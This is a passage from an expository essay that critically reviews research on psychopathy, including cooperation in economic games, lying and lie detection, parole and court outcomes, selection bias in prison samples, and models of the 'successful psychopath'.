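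The correlation would probably be lower in the general population. The researchers deliberately recruited many people with extreme scores, who made up 40% of the sample instead of 5%. A wider spread of scores increases a correlation. If psychopathy scores in the general population were two-thirds as spread out, the same relationship would give a correlation of about .30. Earlier studies, mostly of students, found small correlations or none.

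The money was also hypothetical, and people who look up psychopathy online and agree to take part in research may be unusual. Trained interviewers assessed 44 of the high scorers with the screening version of the psychopathy checklist. These 44 people averaged 14.3 out of 24, below the usual clinical cut-off of 18, so by that standard many were not psychopaths.

The high-psychopathy group reported far more aggression and rule-breaking, but social discounting, the measure of concern for others, statistically accounted for only about 4% of the difference. It accounted for none of it when Nero and colleagues treated psychopathy as a continuous scale. This is a problem for the claim that psychopathy models a capable, uncaring intelligence, which assumes that indifference causes psychopaths' conduct. The true share may be larger, since a few choices about imaginary money measure concern for others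 imperfectly. The questionnaires on psychopathy and antisocial behavior also overlap in content, which leaves less for other factors to explain.

The same data do not support the idea that reasoning ability makes people more generous. With psychopathy held constant, people who did better on a two-minute reasoning test discounted others slightly more steeply, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from earlier research. But the association was weak, and it was no longer reliable when the groups were compared without the misplaced participants.

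### Games with money

In economic games, a player's earnings also depend on what other people do. *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of such games, found that people higher in psychopathy cooperated less but did not differ in how much their decisions took account of possible retaliation.

Two simple games illustrate what it means to take account of retaliation. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. A player who offers nothing in the first game and 40% in the second is responding to the threat of rejection, whether or not they care about fairness.

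This result may differ from the evidence that people with psychopathy learn poorly from punishment because players in a game are usually told who can retaliate and how, so they don't have to discover the danger through their own losses. People high in psychopathy may respond normally to a threat that someone has explained to them and still miss one they have to find for themselves.

Psychopathy raised total earnings in some games and lowered them in others, as one would expect if the situation determines whether cooperating less is profitable.

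### When defection is a selfish mistake

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference with numbers. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, used these payoffs, in points:

| Player's choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
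| Cooperate | 2.5 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a selfish player should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Repetition can change this, for example if the game lasts 40 rounds and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move.

| Player's plan | Points over 40 rounds |
|---|---|
| Cooperate every time | 40 × 2.5 = 100 |
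| Cooperate until the last round, then defect | 39 × 2.5 + 5 = 102.5 |
| Defect in the first five rounds, then cooperate | 5 + 4 × 1 + 0 + 34 × 2.5 = 94 |
| Defect every time | 5 + 39 × 1 = 44 |

Against a tit-for-tat opponent, constant defection gains 2.5 points over steady cooperation in the first round but loses 1.5 in every later round, so it is the worse plan in a game of three or more rounds. A player can see this without caring about the opponent. The best plan is still selfish, since it includes defecting in the last round, when the opponent can no longer respond.

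Against an opponent who cooperates no matter what, constant defection earns 200 points and cooperation earns 100. Defection is therefore a mistake for a selfish player only when the other player will respond to it and the relationship is likely to last. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, steady cooperation earns more than constant defection if the chance of another round is always above 62.5%.

Impatience has the same effect as a relationship that may end soon. A player who values the next round at less than 62.5% of the current one will prefer constant defection to steady cooperation, even if the game is certain to continue.

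Balbuena and colleagues had 60 male students play 40 rounds in pairs for a cent per point. About half had scored in the top quarter of a larger group on a psychopathy questionnaire, and the rest in the bottom quarter. The high scorers were not reliably more likely to defect. They defected 42% of the time in the first round or after the other player cooperated, compared with 45% for low scorers. They were more likely to retaliate, defecting after 78% of the other player's defections, compared with 68% for low scorers. Average earnings were almost identical, at 73 and 74 points, but high scorers did worse when they played each other.

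The readiness to retaliate is compatible with research described in *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it* (Dolan, 2025), where people with more psychopathic traits were less willing to punish unfair behavior, especially when they had to give something up to do so. Both results fit people who punish when they gain from it, because defecting in the prisoner's dilemma earns more than cooperating in the current round.

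Studies of people with more severe psychopathy have found less cooperation. In one described by Balbuena and colleagues, 24 male psychopathic inpatients, ten of them prison inmates, played against a computer that forgave a single defection, and they defected more often than men from the general population. In another, prisoners higher in psychopathy cooperated less and were more willing to take bribes. A third found that fearless dominance, a trait close to boldness, helped players against a forgiving opponent and hurt them against a harsh one. The students' near-normal behavior may therefore not extend to prisoners. The students also had little reason to think hard, because the stakes were less than a dollar.

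Students low in psychopathy made selfish mistakes too. When the researchers simulated both groups' habits against tit-for-tat, the high-psychopathy pattern earned about 78 points over 40 rounds and the low-psychopathy pattern about 82. Steady cooperation would have earned roughly 20 points more than either. A patient player with no concern for the opponent could have outscored both groups by noticing that the opponent copied every move and cooperating.

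## Lying and manipulation

Tit-for-tat works because each player sees what the other has just done. A lie can hide a defection, so a good liar could exploit people for a long time without retaliation. Many people assume that psychopaths do this. The assumption combines four claims: that people high in psychopathy lie more often than others, lie more convincingly, are better at catching other people's lies, and get what they want by lying.

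A person can lie often, lie convincingly or benefit from lying without doing the other two. Someone who lies constantly may do it so badly that nobody believes them anymore, while a skilled liar may rarely lie. A convincing lie can also leave the liar worse off, for example by getting them a job they can't do.

### How often they lie

People high in psychopathy lie more often partly by definition, since pathological lying and manipulation account for half the points on the PCL-R's interpersonal facet. Psychopathy questionnaires also ask about deception. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature of Lying* (Verschuere and in ´t Hout, 2016) used one in which three of the ten scales measure deceptive behavior. Another asks people whether they think they could beat a lie detector. When people with high scores on such questionnaires also report telling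 many lies, they are largely repeating answers they have already given.

Recording whether people lie in a task avoids some of this circularity. In *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad (SD4)* (2024), 751 people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and the researchers counted the 74 who claimed more than 13 as liars. These people scored half a standard deviation higher on psychopathy than the rest, a correlation of .15. The task detected only blatant lies, since someone who solved five puzzles and claimed ten counted as honest. Lying correlated about as strongly with sadism (.16) and Machiavellianism (.12), so it was not specific to psychopathy.

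Verschuere and in 't Hout tested whether offenders would lie even when it was likely to cost them money. They asked 50 violent offenders in Dutch forensic institutions simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was 2014. They told the men to lie on 40 trials, tell the truth on another 40, and choose for themselves on the last 40. Each man started with €5 and lost 5 cents for a wrong key press and 20 cents for a slow one, both of which are more likely when a person is lying.

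The men in the top third for grandiose and manipulative traits chose to lie on 31% of the free trials, compared with 10% for the bottom third. Verschuere and in ´t Hout consider this preliminary evidence of compulsive lying, but some men might have lied for fun because they were bored and lying cost them little money. The men pressed the wrong key on 32% of the trials that required a lie and 18% of those that required the truth, so the extra errors cost less than a cent per lie, plus any penalties for slowness. Many of the high scorers also lied on about half the trials, as they would have if they were pressing keys at random.

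Callous and unemotional traits, the study's closest measure of not caring, correlated only weakly with choosing to lie (.13), and that correlation could easily be due to chance. Indifference to others may therefore matter less than a manipulative style for how often people lie, though a question about the year gives people little chance to show indifference to anyone.

Guilt may explain part of the difference in everyday lying. In *A few prolific liars in Japan* (2021), students with higher psychopathy scores reported telling more lies, and their lower guilt statistically accounted for this. The causation could also run the other way, with frequent lying reducing guilt. A small minority of people tell a large share of all lies. In *Pants on fire* (2024), Decrop and Docherty estimate that around 5% of people are prolific liars, some of whom lie for fun or for no reason.

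Motives for lying also differ between the dark traits. Research cited in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (2023) linked narcissism and Machiavellianism to lies told for gain, and psychopathy to lying for no reason. Cleckley's patients, who lied for almost nothing, fit this description. Some people may lie because they enjoy it: *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a 2026 review, describes two studies in which people with more dark traits reported more positive emotions when lying. Frequent lying is therefore not in itself a sign of strategic competence.

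### Lying to researchers

If people high in psychopathy lie so much, their questionnaire answers might be worthless, which would undermine much of the research on generosity and empathy described above. *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* (Ray, Hall and colleagues, 2013) examined this in a meta-analysis of 45 studies whose participants had taken both a psychopathy questionnaire and a scale designed to catch false answers. Some of these scales measure "faking good" by counting claims to unlikely virtues, and others measure "faking bad" by counting reports of bizarre or very rare symptoms.

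| Psychopathy score | Correlation with faking good | Correlation with faking bad |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −.11 | +.27 |
| Roughly Factor 1 | .00 | +.07 |
| Roughly Factor 2 | −.16 | +.32 |

People with high psychopathy scores claimed slightly fewer unlikely virtues than others and reported more strange symptoms, so they did not generally try to look good. The impulsive and antisocial traits accounted for most of both correlations. Impulsive people are not necessarily inventing symptoms, because careless answers also raise scores on some faking-bad scales, and an impulsive person who admits to many faults may be telling the truth.

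The analysis can't detect people who hide their psychopathic traits well, because they would score low on psychopathy. The participants also had little reason to lie, since they were taking part in research and had been promised confidentiality. Incentives seem to matter. Ray and colleagues describe a study of court-ordered assessments in which defendants high in psychopathy scored higher on several measures of faked mental illness. Deliberate lying therefore probably doesn't badly distort questionnaire results from volunteers, but the same questionnaire would be much less trustworthy in a parole assessment.

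### How well they lie

In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015), 75 adults lied to each other face to face. They sat in circles of five and took turns speaking for 20 to 30 seconds on topics such as animal testing. A tablet showed the speaker whether to give their real opinion or a false one, and the other four judged whether the speaker was lying. Everyone told the truth once and lied once on each of eight topics. The best liars and the best judges could win £50.

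Counting how many of a person's lies succeed would not measure skill at lying, because some people seem honest whatever they say. The researchers therefore used a standard measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(L) − z(T)

Here L is the share of a speaker's lies that listeners called lies, T is the share of the speaker's truths that they called lies, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A lower d′ means the speaker is a better liar. If listeners doubted 60% of someone's lies and 40% of their truths, d′ would be about 0.5. If they doubted 30% of both, d′ would be zero, because they couldn't tell the lies from the truths.

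In a study of 75 volunteers, psychopathy had almost no relation to lying skill. The correlation was .06 in the direction of better lying, with a 95% interval of about −.17 to +.29, which rules out a large advantage but not a modest one. People higher in psychopathy also seemed no more credible overall. Few if any of the volunteers are likely to have scored above the PCL-R cut-off, so the study can't show how well severe psychopaths lie.

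People who considered lying acceptable lied somewhat better (r = .25), perhaps because they had more practice. But Wright and colleagues tested 20 correlations between traits and performance, and one would be expected to reach significance by chance. Psychopathy was also only weakly related to considering lying acceptable (r = .10), so this attitude would be a poor explanation for any special skill at lying in psychopaths.

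People high in psychopathy may overrate their ability to lie. Wright and colleagues cite research in which they rated themselves as better at deceiving others than people low in psychopathy rated themselves, without clear evidence that they were better. Similarly, Ray and colleagues report that people with higher psychopathy scores were more willing to fake a mental illness and more confident that they could do it, but psychopathy did not reliably predict success.

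Lying also took about as much effort for the Dutch offenders with high psychopathy scores as for the others. The men took about a tenth of a second longer to lie than to tell the truth, and the correlation between psychopathy and this delay was only −.11. Lying increased errors less in more callous men, but when two men with extreme scores were excluded, the correlation fell from −.29 to −.22 and was no longer reliable. The men answered by pressing keys, so the study did not test whether their faces or voices would have given them away.

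The evidence doesn't establish that psychopathic people can beat a polygraph, which records bodily reactions such as sweating, though one might expect this of people with little fear or guilt. Verschuere and in ´t Hout describe research on psychopathy and deception, including polygraph tests, as inconsistent, and see only weak support for the idea that psychopathic people lie easily.

### Learning to lie faster

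People high in psychopathy might improve more at lying with practice, even if they start with ordinary skill. The psychologists Robin Shao and Tatia Lee tested this in 2017 with 52 students in Hong Kong, 29 with high psychopathy scores and 23 with low ones. The students gave true or false answers about whether they knew the faces in photographs, practiced, and did the task again. Cosmos' *Psychopaths are better at learning to lie* reports that the high scorers became faster at giving false answers and the low scorers did not. The groups had not differed before practice.

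Brain scans suggested that the high scorers also needed less effort to lie. In a statement quoted by IBTimes UK, Lee said that activity related to attention, working memory and inhibition fell in high scorers during lying, while activity related to lying rose in low scorers. She suggested that this extra effort may be one reason the low scorers didn't get faster.

Speed is only a small part of lying well. The students didn't have to convince anyone, and quickly answering "no" about a photograph is very different from telling a plausible story. It is also odd that the low scorers didn't improve, since earlier research described in *Learning to Lie* (2012) found that lying becomes easier for ordinary participants during periods when they lie often. The low scorers' lack of improvement in Hong Kong may be specific to that task, and a larger study would need to reproduce the difference before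 it could count as a general advantage.

### Catching other people's lies

A manipulator would also benefit from knowing when others are lying. In Wright and colleagues' study, the correlation between psychopathy and catching lies was −.06, again close to zero. Judges were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, so there was little skill for psychopathy to correlate with.

*High-Stakes Lie Detection, Primary and Secondary Psychopathy* tested 150 volunteers aged 18 to 30, who watched 26 televised appeals online for information about people who had disappeared or been murdered. In half the cases, the person making the appeal later turned out to be the murderer. The volunteers did better than chance at spotting the liars. Men with more "primary" psychopathic traits, the interpersonal and emotional ones, were better at it, while women with more of these traits were worse.

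The researchers had predicted the advantage for men from the theory that psychopathy helps men exploit others. But the difference between the sexes explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, and only about 60 of the volunteers were men. Primary and secondary traits also correlated at about .65 within each sex, and they related to accuracy in opposite directions once the analysis separated them. Separating two scales that overlap this much often produces unstable results. Two earlier studies found no relation between psychopathy and lie detection, so a general advantage seems unlikely.

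### Parole boards and courts

Prison records provide the best evidence that manipulation works. Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, reviewed the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prisons. Those high in psychopathy were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to get conditional release, even though they had longer criminal histories. The pattern held for both sexual and non-sexual offenders.

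Porter and colleagues had predicted this result because they expected psychopathic men to perform convincingly at parole hearings. They concluded that these men are very good at persuading parole boards. But they worked from files and did not measure how anyone performed at a hearing. The boards may have responded to something else in the men's records, such as time served or courses completed.

The PCL-R itself may also have contributed to the difference. One of its items gives up to two points for a revoked conditional release, so only men who have been granted such a release can score on it. If the same past releases counted toward both a man's PCL-R score and his success with parole boards, the two would be related even if he had persuaded nobody. Two points out of 40 probably can't explain the whole difference, but they can move a man across the cut-off.

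Factor 1 did not predict parole boards' decisions about 207 sex offenders at a treatment center in Massachusetts, although it should have if charm persuades the boards. The researchers were surprised that men with higher Factor 2 scores were more likely to be selected for gradual release. Among men with pronounced Factor 1 traits, however, those with high Factor 2 scores were less likely to be selected. The boards may have recognized that these men were manipulative, or only that they were dangerous.

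Finnish courts seem to have treated psychopathic offenders somewhat more leniently than others. Among 546 people convicted of homicide in Finland between 1995 and 2004, those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to have left the scene, to deny responsibility, to receive a reduced sentence and to appeal successfully. They may have persuaded the courts, but leaving the scene and not confessing also give prosecutors less evidence, which can lead to a lighter sentence without any persuasion. Experience with courts might help too. However, the data cover only convicted people, so they exclude anyone who talked their way out of a conviction.

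Many of these men also succeed in getting out of prison but don't stay out for long. Porter, Birt and Boer (2001), in *Investigation of the Criminal and Conditional Release Profiles of Canadian Federal Offenders*, compared 93 men who reached the PCL-R cut-off of 30 with 224 who did not. The high scorers failed on release significantly faster at every stage of adulthood. They also did worse on release as they grew older, while the other men did better. Their ratio of charges to convictions gave no sign that decades of experience with the legal system had made them better at manipulating it. Cleckley's Max, whose parole ended in a bar fight, is a fair example of failure on release.

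### Exceptional skill or more attempts

Ordinary skill at lying, used more often and with less guilt, explains most of this evidence better than exceptional skill does. An ordinary liar has good odds because most people are poor at catching lies. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* cites a meta-analysis of 247 samples in which judges were right only 54% of the time. If each stranger has a 50% chance of believing a story, someone who tells it to six strangers has a 98% chance of fooling at least one. Guilt or embarrassment would stop many people after one or two attempts.

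Psychopaths' reputation as brilliant liars could also arise because clinicians and victims hear mostly about successful lies. If one stranger believes a story and loses money while five others don't believe it, the one has something to tell the police or a psychiatrist, and the five probably forget about it.

The evidence for a real advantage in lying and manipulation comes mainly from the Canadian parole decisions and from the verbal fluency of prisoners with high interpersonal scores, which may well help them at a parole hearing. A good test would have prisoners with known facet scores tell truths and lies to experienced interviewers, who would judge each statement without seeing the prisoners' files. If interviewers were worse at distinguishing lies from truths (a lower d′) when prisoners had higher interpersonal scores, that would indicate that these men are skilled at lying and don't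 just lie often.

### Long deceptions

Lies in laboratory studies last from a second to half a minute, and the experimenter usually decides when people lie. Someone who deceives an employer or a spouse for years has to remember what they said, keep apart people who might compare what they were told, and avoid unnecessary lies. Knowing when to tell the truth may matter more than having a convincing face. All three tasks depend on planning and self-control, which tend to be weaker in disinhibited people.

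Small differences in skill also add up over time. Suppose a deception could be discovered on 50 occasions. A liar with a 95% chance of getting through each one has an 8% chance of getting through them all, while one with a 99% chance has a 60% chance. An experiment with 16 statements per person could easily miss a difference of four percentage points. The null results from the laboratory therefore can't rule out an advantage in long deceptions.

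They don't provide evidence for one either, and the offenders' repeated failures on release suggest that many psychopathic people can't keep up a good impression for long. But those men came from prisons, and people who deceive successfully for decades may never end up there. To study such people, researchers would have to follow a broad group for years and compare what its members told their partners and employers with independent records, though the most successful deceivers would still be the hardest to identify.

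## Psychopathic traits in and out of prison

Much of what researchers know about severe psychopathy comes from prisoners, partly because psychopathic people are easier to find in prison. About 1% of the general population and 25% of prisoners are psychopathic, according to estimates cited in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, by Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo. At those rates, a researcher who needs 50 psychopathic participants would have to assess about 200 prisoners or 5,000 members of the public. *Psychopathy to Altruism* gives lower estimates for prisoners, of 16% for men in the United States, and about 8% for men and 2% for women in England and Wales.

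Most psychopathic people are outside prison. About 0.7% of American adults are in prison or jail. If 16% to 25% of them are psychopathic, and 1% of all adults are, then between 11% and 18% of the country's psychopathic adults are incarcerated at any one time. This estimate is rough because the 1% figure depends heavily on the instrument used to measure psychopathy, as *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* points out. Many of those outside have been in prison before or will be later.

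### How prison changes the comparison

Ascertainment bias is distortion that arises because the people studied were selected in a way related to the question. Prison can create it even when two traits have nothing to do with each other. Imagine 10,000 people, half of them with a low IQ. Ten percent are high in psychopathy, whatever their IQ. Both traits raise the risk of going to prison:

| Group | People | Risk of prison | In prison | Outside |
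|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 4,500 | 1% | 45 | 4,455 |
| Low IQ only | 4,500 | 4% | 180 | 4,320 |
| High psychopathy only | 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 |
| Both | 500 | 13% | 65 | 435 |

Of the 115 psychopathic prisoners, 65 (57%) have a low IQ, compared with 49% of the 885 psychopathic people outside prison and 80% of the 225 other prisoners. Psychopathic prisoners therefore seem less intelligent than psychopathic people outside prison and more intelligent than other prisoners, even though psychopathy and IQ are unrelated in the population.

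Prisoners with psychopathic traits have a lower average IQ than people outside prison in this example because a low IQ raises the risk of imprisonment. Their average is still higher than that of other prisoners, because people without psychopathic traits are usually in prison for some other reason, and the only other reason in this example is a low IQ. A psychologist who tested only the prisoners would find a correlation of about +.25 between psychopathy and IQ, and might conclude that psychopaths are clever.

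The gap in IQ between psychopathic prisoners and other prisoners depends on how the risks from low IQ and psychopathy combine. In the table, the risks add. A low IQ adds three percentage points to a person's risk of prison, and psychopathy adds nine. If the risks multiplied instead, so that a low IQ quadrupled everyone's risk, people with both traits would have a 40% risk, and 200 of them would go to prison. Of the 250 psychopathic prisoners, 80% would then have a low IQ, the same share as among other prisoners. But the gap between psychopathic people in and out of prison would widen, because only 40% of those outside would have a low IQ.

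Real data on IQ show little sign of a distortion as large as the one in the table. The pooled correlation between psychopathy and IQ was about the same in prisons as in the community, whereas in the example the prison correlation would be well above the community one. Either the risks come closer to multiplying than the example assumes, or IQ affects the chance of prison less.

The same arithmetic applies to any trait that raises the risk of imprisonment, and it can hide a real link as easily as it can create a false one. For example, poor planning could replace low IQ in the table, with the risks unchanged. If about 75% of psychopathic people and 50% of everyone else planned poorly, poor planners would make up 80% of both groups of prisoners. A prison study would then find no link between psychopathy and planning, even though the two were strongly linked outside prison.

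The masking effect is probably small in the tower test of 811 prisoners, in which psychopathy was unrelated to performance. Those men did as well as the general population on average. If being bad at tower puzzles made prison much more likely, prisoners as a group should have scored below the norm. The effect is a greater worry for planning that puzzles don't measure, such as thinking about the police before committing a burglary.

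### Failure built into the checklist

The PCL-R itself adds another distortion, because it gives points for impulsivity, for lacking realistic long-term goals and for having had a conditional release revoked. A man might lie, manipulate and feel nothing for his victims, but plan carefully and never attract the attention of the police. He could get all 16 points on Factor 1, 2 for being easily bored, 2 for living off others and 4 for promiscuity and short marriages. His total would be 24, and he could reach the cut-off of 30 only by managing his life worse.

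Some notorious murderers score below the cut-off for this reason. Brooks, Fritzon and colleagues (2020), in *Criminal and Noncriminal Psychopathy*, describe a study in which trained raters scored five American serial killers. Only Ted Bundy reached the cut-off, with 34. John Wayne Gacy, who murdered at least 33 young men and boys while running a building business, scored 27, with the full 16 points on Factor 1 but only 9 on Factor 2. Gary Ridgway, who avoided capture for almost two decades, scored 19, with 4.5 points on Factor 2.

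When researchers select people who score 30 or more and then find that psychopaths lead chaotic lives, the finding is partly a result of the selection rule. The item on revoked release, which already complicated the parole studies, also makes the link between psychopathy and failure on release partly circular.

### The dispute over crime

Whether such items belong in the checklist depends on what psychopathy is. In *Is Criminal Behavior a Central Component of Psychopathy?*, Skeem and Cooke (2010) argued that criminal behavior is correlated with psychopathy but is not a component of it. They warned that psychologists were close to treating the PCL-R as psychopathy itself rather than as one attempt to measure it.

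Factor analysis sorts test items into groups that tend to go together, and supporters of the four-facet structure used it to show that the antisocial items form one of the groups. Skeem and Cooke replied that analyzing the PCL-R's items without a theory can't reveal the essence of psychopathy. If a checklist contains several items about crime, they will probably form a group whether crime is part of the condition or a result of it. An earlier model by Cooke and Christine Michie kept the interpersonal, emotional and lifestyle traits and dropped the antisocial ones. Gao and Raine (2010) explain in *Successful and Unsuccessful Psychopaths* that the model treats antisocial behavior as a result of the emotional impairment, so it shouldn't be a criterion for diagnosing psychopathy.

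Skeem and Cooke also objected to the common belief that psychopathy is a violent form of antisocial personality disorder. The PCL-R helps predict violence, but mostly through Factor 2. The interpersonal and affective traits, which are more specific to psychopathy, add little.

Hare and his colleague Craig Neumann replied that they did not regard criminality as essential either. They consider psychopathy to include antisociality, which is broader than criminality: a disposition to violate other people's rights and expectations, which a person can have without breaking the law. Hare had warned in the 1990s against confusing psychopathy with crime. Cleckley's criteria, which include antisocial behavior without an adequate motive, also give their position some support.

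The distinction between antisociality and crime is reasonable, but the PCL-R doesn't observe it very well. Poor behavioral control and early conduct problems don't require a criminal record. Juvenile delinquency, revoked release and varied crimes usually do, and they are worth up to 6 points. (The argument was bitter as well as technical. Jarrett (2010), in *What's this psychopathy hoo-ha all about?*, writes that Skeem and Cooke's article had been on hold since 2007, reportedly because Hare's lawyers threatened a libel suit.)

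Skeem and Cooke's definition is more useful for studying how an uncaring mind behaves, because it treats bad conduct as a possible result of psychopathy and so lets researchers test how often it follows. If bad conduct were part of psychopathy, "psychopaths behave badly" would be partly true by definition. Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo combined ten meta-analyses with about 77,000 participants and found a correlation of .284 between psychopathy and "dangerousness", which included aggression, violence and reoffending. Crime items may inflate the correlation, but they can't fully explain it, because it was stronger with self-report questionnaires than with clinical rating scales such as the PCL-R. The questionnaires, however, have the overlap problem noted earlier.

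### Looking for psychopaths in the newspaper

In the 1970s the psychologist Cathy Widom tried to find psychopathic people outside institutions by advertising in Boston newspapers. In one advertisement, quoted in *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath* (Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2014), she asked for "charming, aggressive, carefree people who are impulsively irresponsible" but good at handling people and looking after themselves.

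Her 1977 study included 28 men. Several had jobs such as business manager or investment banker, but most came from the lower social classes, and only about a quarter had any college education. According to Gao and Raine, 64% (18 men) had been arrested as adults and 18% (five men) had been convicted. Almost half had received outpatient psychiatric care. Smith and colleagues call them troublemakers who had largely escaped the legal system.

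Widom's method replaced the selection bias of prison samples with another, because an advertisement for impulsive, irresponsible people attracts people with those traits. A cautious person with no concern for others would have little reason to answer it, and perhaps good reason not to.

People recruited outside prison may still have spent time in custody. When other researchers used Widom's advertisements in the 1990s, 93% of their recruits had been in custody. In a 1983 study of medical students, seven of the eight "adaptive sociopaths" admitted to having been arrested, compared with two of the eight students in the comparison group. The adaptive sociopaths were also more impulsive on the Porteus Maze, but they reported no more antisocial behavior in adulthood than the comparison group. They were selected by their scores on an older personality questionnaire, which Gao and Raine consider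 a poor measure of psychopathy, especially of its interpersonal and affective side.

One result from this early work does suggest that prison studies exaggerate impatience. Widom and Joseph Newman repeated the newspaper study with 40 people in Bloomington, Indiana, and didn't find the difficulty waiting for rewards that Newman's group reported in psychopathic prisoners. But that sample is too small to rule out a modest difference.

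In other respects, people in and out of prison look similar. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* notes growing evidence that traits such as fearlessness and poor impulse control have many of the same correlates in both groups. Prison studies therefore still have some value, but they are least trustworthy on questions about who fails and why, because their participants were selected partly for having failed.

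### Convicted and unconvicted men

A more direct approach is to compare psychopathic people with and without convictions. Ishikawa, Raine and colleagues (2001) did this in *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths*. They recruited both groups through temporary employment agencies, where they expected psychopathic people to be relatively common. Using the PCL-R to assess psychopathy and official records to check for convictions, they identified 13 "successful" psychopaths without a conviction, 16 "unsuccessful" ones with at least one, and a comparison group of 26 people low in psychopathy.

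The unconvicted psychopaths did better than the convicted psychopaths and the comparison group on a card-sorting test of the ability to switch between rules. Their hearts also reacted more strongly to a stressful task, while the convicted psychopaths' hearts reacted less than the comparison group's. The groups did not differ in full-scale IQ. Gao and Raine suggest that flexible thinking and a strong stress response help some psychopathic people notice danger and avoid getting caught.

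If the result is right, the men who avoided conviction were more nervous than those who were convicted. This doesn't fit the popular image of the successful psychopath as someone who stays calm under pressure.

However, the groups were very small, so the study could reliably detect only a large difference. The order of events is also unclear, because drug use, head injuries and prison itself could all worsen performance on a card-sorting test, and convicted men are likely to have had more of each. Later brain scans showed less gray matter in parts of the prefrontal cortex and amygdala in the convicted psychopaths but not in the unconvicted ones. Gao and Raine present this as supporting evidence, but the scans involved the same small pool of men, so they are not an independent replication.

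A separate study compared 22 psychopathic people with criminal records and 16 without. Both groups were worse than non-psychopathic people at recognizing fear in faces, and by about the same amount. Together with the card-sorting result, this suggests that psychopathic people with and without criminal records share an emotional deficit but differ in self-control. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a few dozen people.

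Even psychopathic prisoners may control themselves when enough is at stake. Brooks and colleagues describe research on homicide in which 93.3% of the killings by psychopathic offenders were instrumental (done for some further goal, such as money), compared with 48.4% of those by other offenders. The psychologists Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter called this "selective impulsivity", meaning that psychopathic people act on a whim when little is at stake and deliberate when the consequences are serious. But a killing with a purpose isn't necessarily well planned, and all these killers were caught.

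### Young offenders who gained control

Studies that follow people for years can show whether changes in self-control come before or after changes in their lives. Lasko and Chester (2021), in *What makes a "successful" psychopath?*, used data on 1,354 American adolescents who had committed serious offenses. Over seven years, the adolescents regularly answered questions about their psychopathic traits, impulse control, suppression of aggression and crimes. Lasko and Chester counted those who did not reoffend as successful.

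Adolescents who started with more grandiose and manipulative traits improved faster in impulse control and in suppressing aggression. Young (2020) explains in *"Successful" psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses* that this difference was considerably larger among those who didn't reoffend. The result changed little when a different number of offenses counted as failure, and it also held when success meant being enrolled in school. Lasko and Chester conclude that some psychopathic people compensate for strong antisocial impulses by developing more self-control.

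The large sample makes this much better evidence than the comparison of 29 psychopathic men, but the participants reported both their self-control and their crimes, and a grandiose, manipulative young man may well exaggerate how much he has improved. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because staying in school and out of custody may help someone learn self-control. Everyone in the study had already committed a serious crime, so it excluded equally manipulative people who had been careful from the start.

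The traits that predicted improvement were grandiosity and manipulativeness, so the study provides less evidence about callousness. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* addresses callousness more directly. It identified a group of young people who remained callous and unemotional over time but had few symptoms of conduct disorder, which suggests that callousness can persist for years without serious misconduct. The group also had low anxiety and little reactive aggression, which is angry aggression in response to provocation. The low aggression is less surprising, since frequent fighting is itself a symptom of conduct disorder. Their low anxiety fits poorly with the strong stress response of Ishikawa's unconvicted men.

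### Three models of success

Lilienfeld, Watts and Smith (2015), in *Successful Psychopathy*, compared three explanations of why some psychopathic people do well. Each predicts a different pattern:

| Model | How successful psychopaths differ | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Differential severity | They have a milder degree of the same condition | Lower scores on all the traits; success becomes rarer as total scores rise |
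| Moderated expression | They have the same traits plus other strengths, such as intelligence or good parenting | The same traits do less damage in people with those strengths |
| Differential configuration | They have a different mix of traits, such as more boldness and less disinhibition | Equal total scores, but different profiles |

Cleckley held something like the severity model, since he regarded his businessmen and physicians as incomplete cases. If he was right, successful psychopaths reveal little about extreme indifference, because they have less of it. *Is the 'successful psychopath' a myth or reality?* (Levesque, 2015) describes a study that seems to count against the model, though its sample of 29 people is too small to refute it. The model predicts that people with convictions will score higher on every trait, but those in the study scored higher than the others on charm and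 guiltlessness and lower on other traits.

The Victorian explorer Richard Burton illustrates moderated expression. Some psychologists consider him a successful psychopath because he was fearless, insincere and apparently indifferent to killing. Smith and colleagues quote a suggestion that he might have turned to crime if his father had been a butcher instead of an army colonel. Among the violent young Swedes described earlier, a higher IQ did not weaken the link between callousness and antisocial behavior, even though intelligence is an obvious candidate for a protective strength.

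Evidence for the configuration model includes a survey of 146 psychologists, lawyers and professors about successful psychopaths they had known. Respondents described these people as more self-disciplined than psychopaths are usually thought to be. But respondents already knew these people had succeeded, which makes it natural to remember them as disciplined.

Sellbom, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested the last two models directly in *Evaluation of the moderated-expression and differential configuration hypotheses*. Meanness was more strongly linked to crime in people who were also disinhibited, misused alcohol or drugs, or had more trouble processing emotion. This suggests that how much harm callousness leads to depends on what accompanies it. Boldness was less of a risk factor for crime in people with higher incomes.

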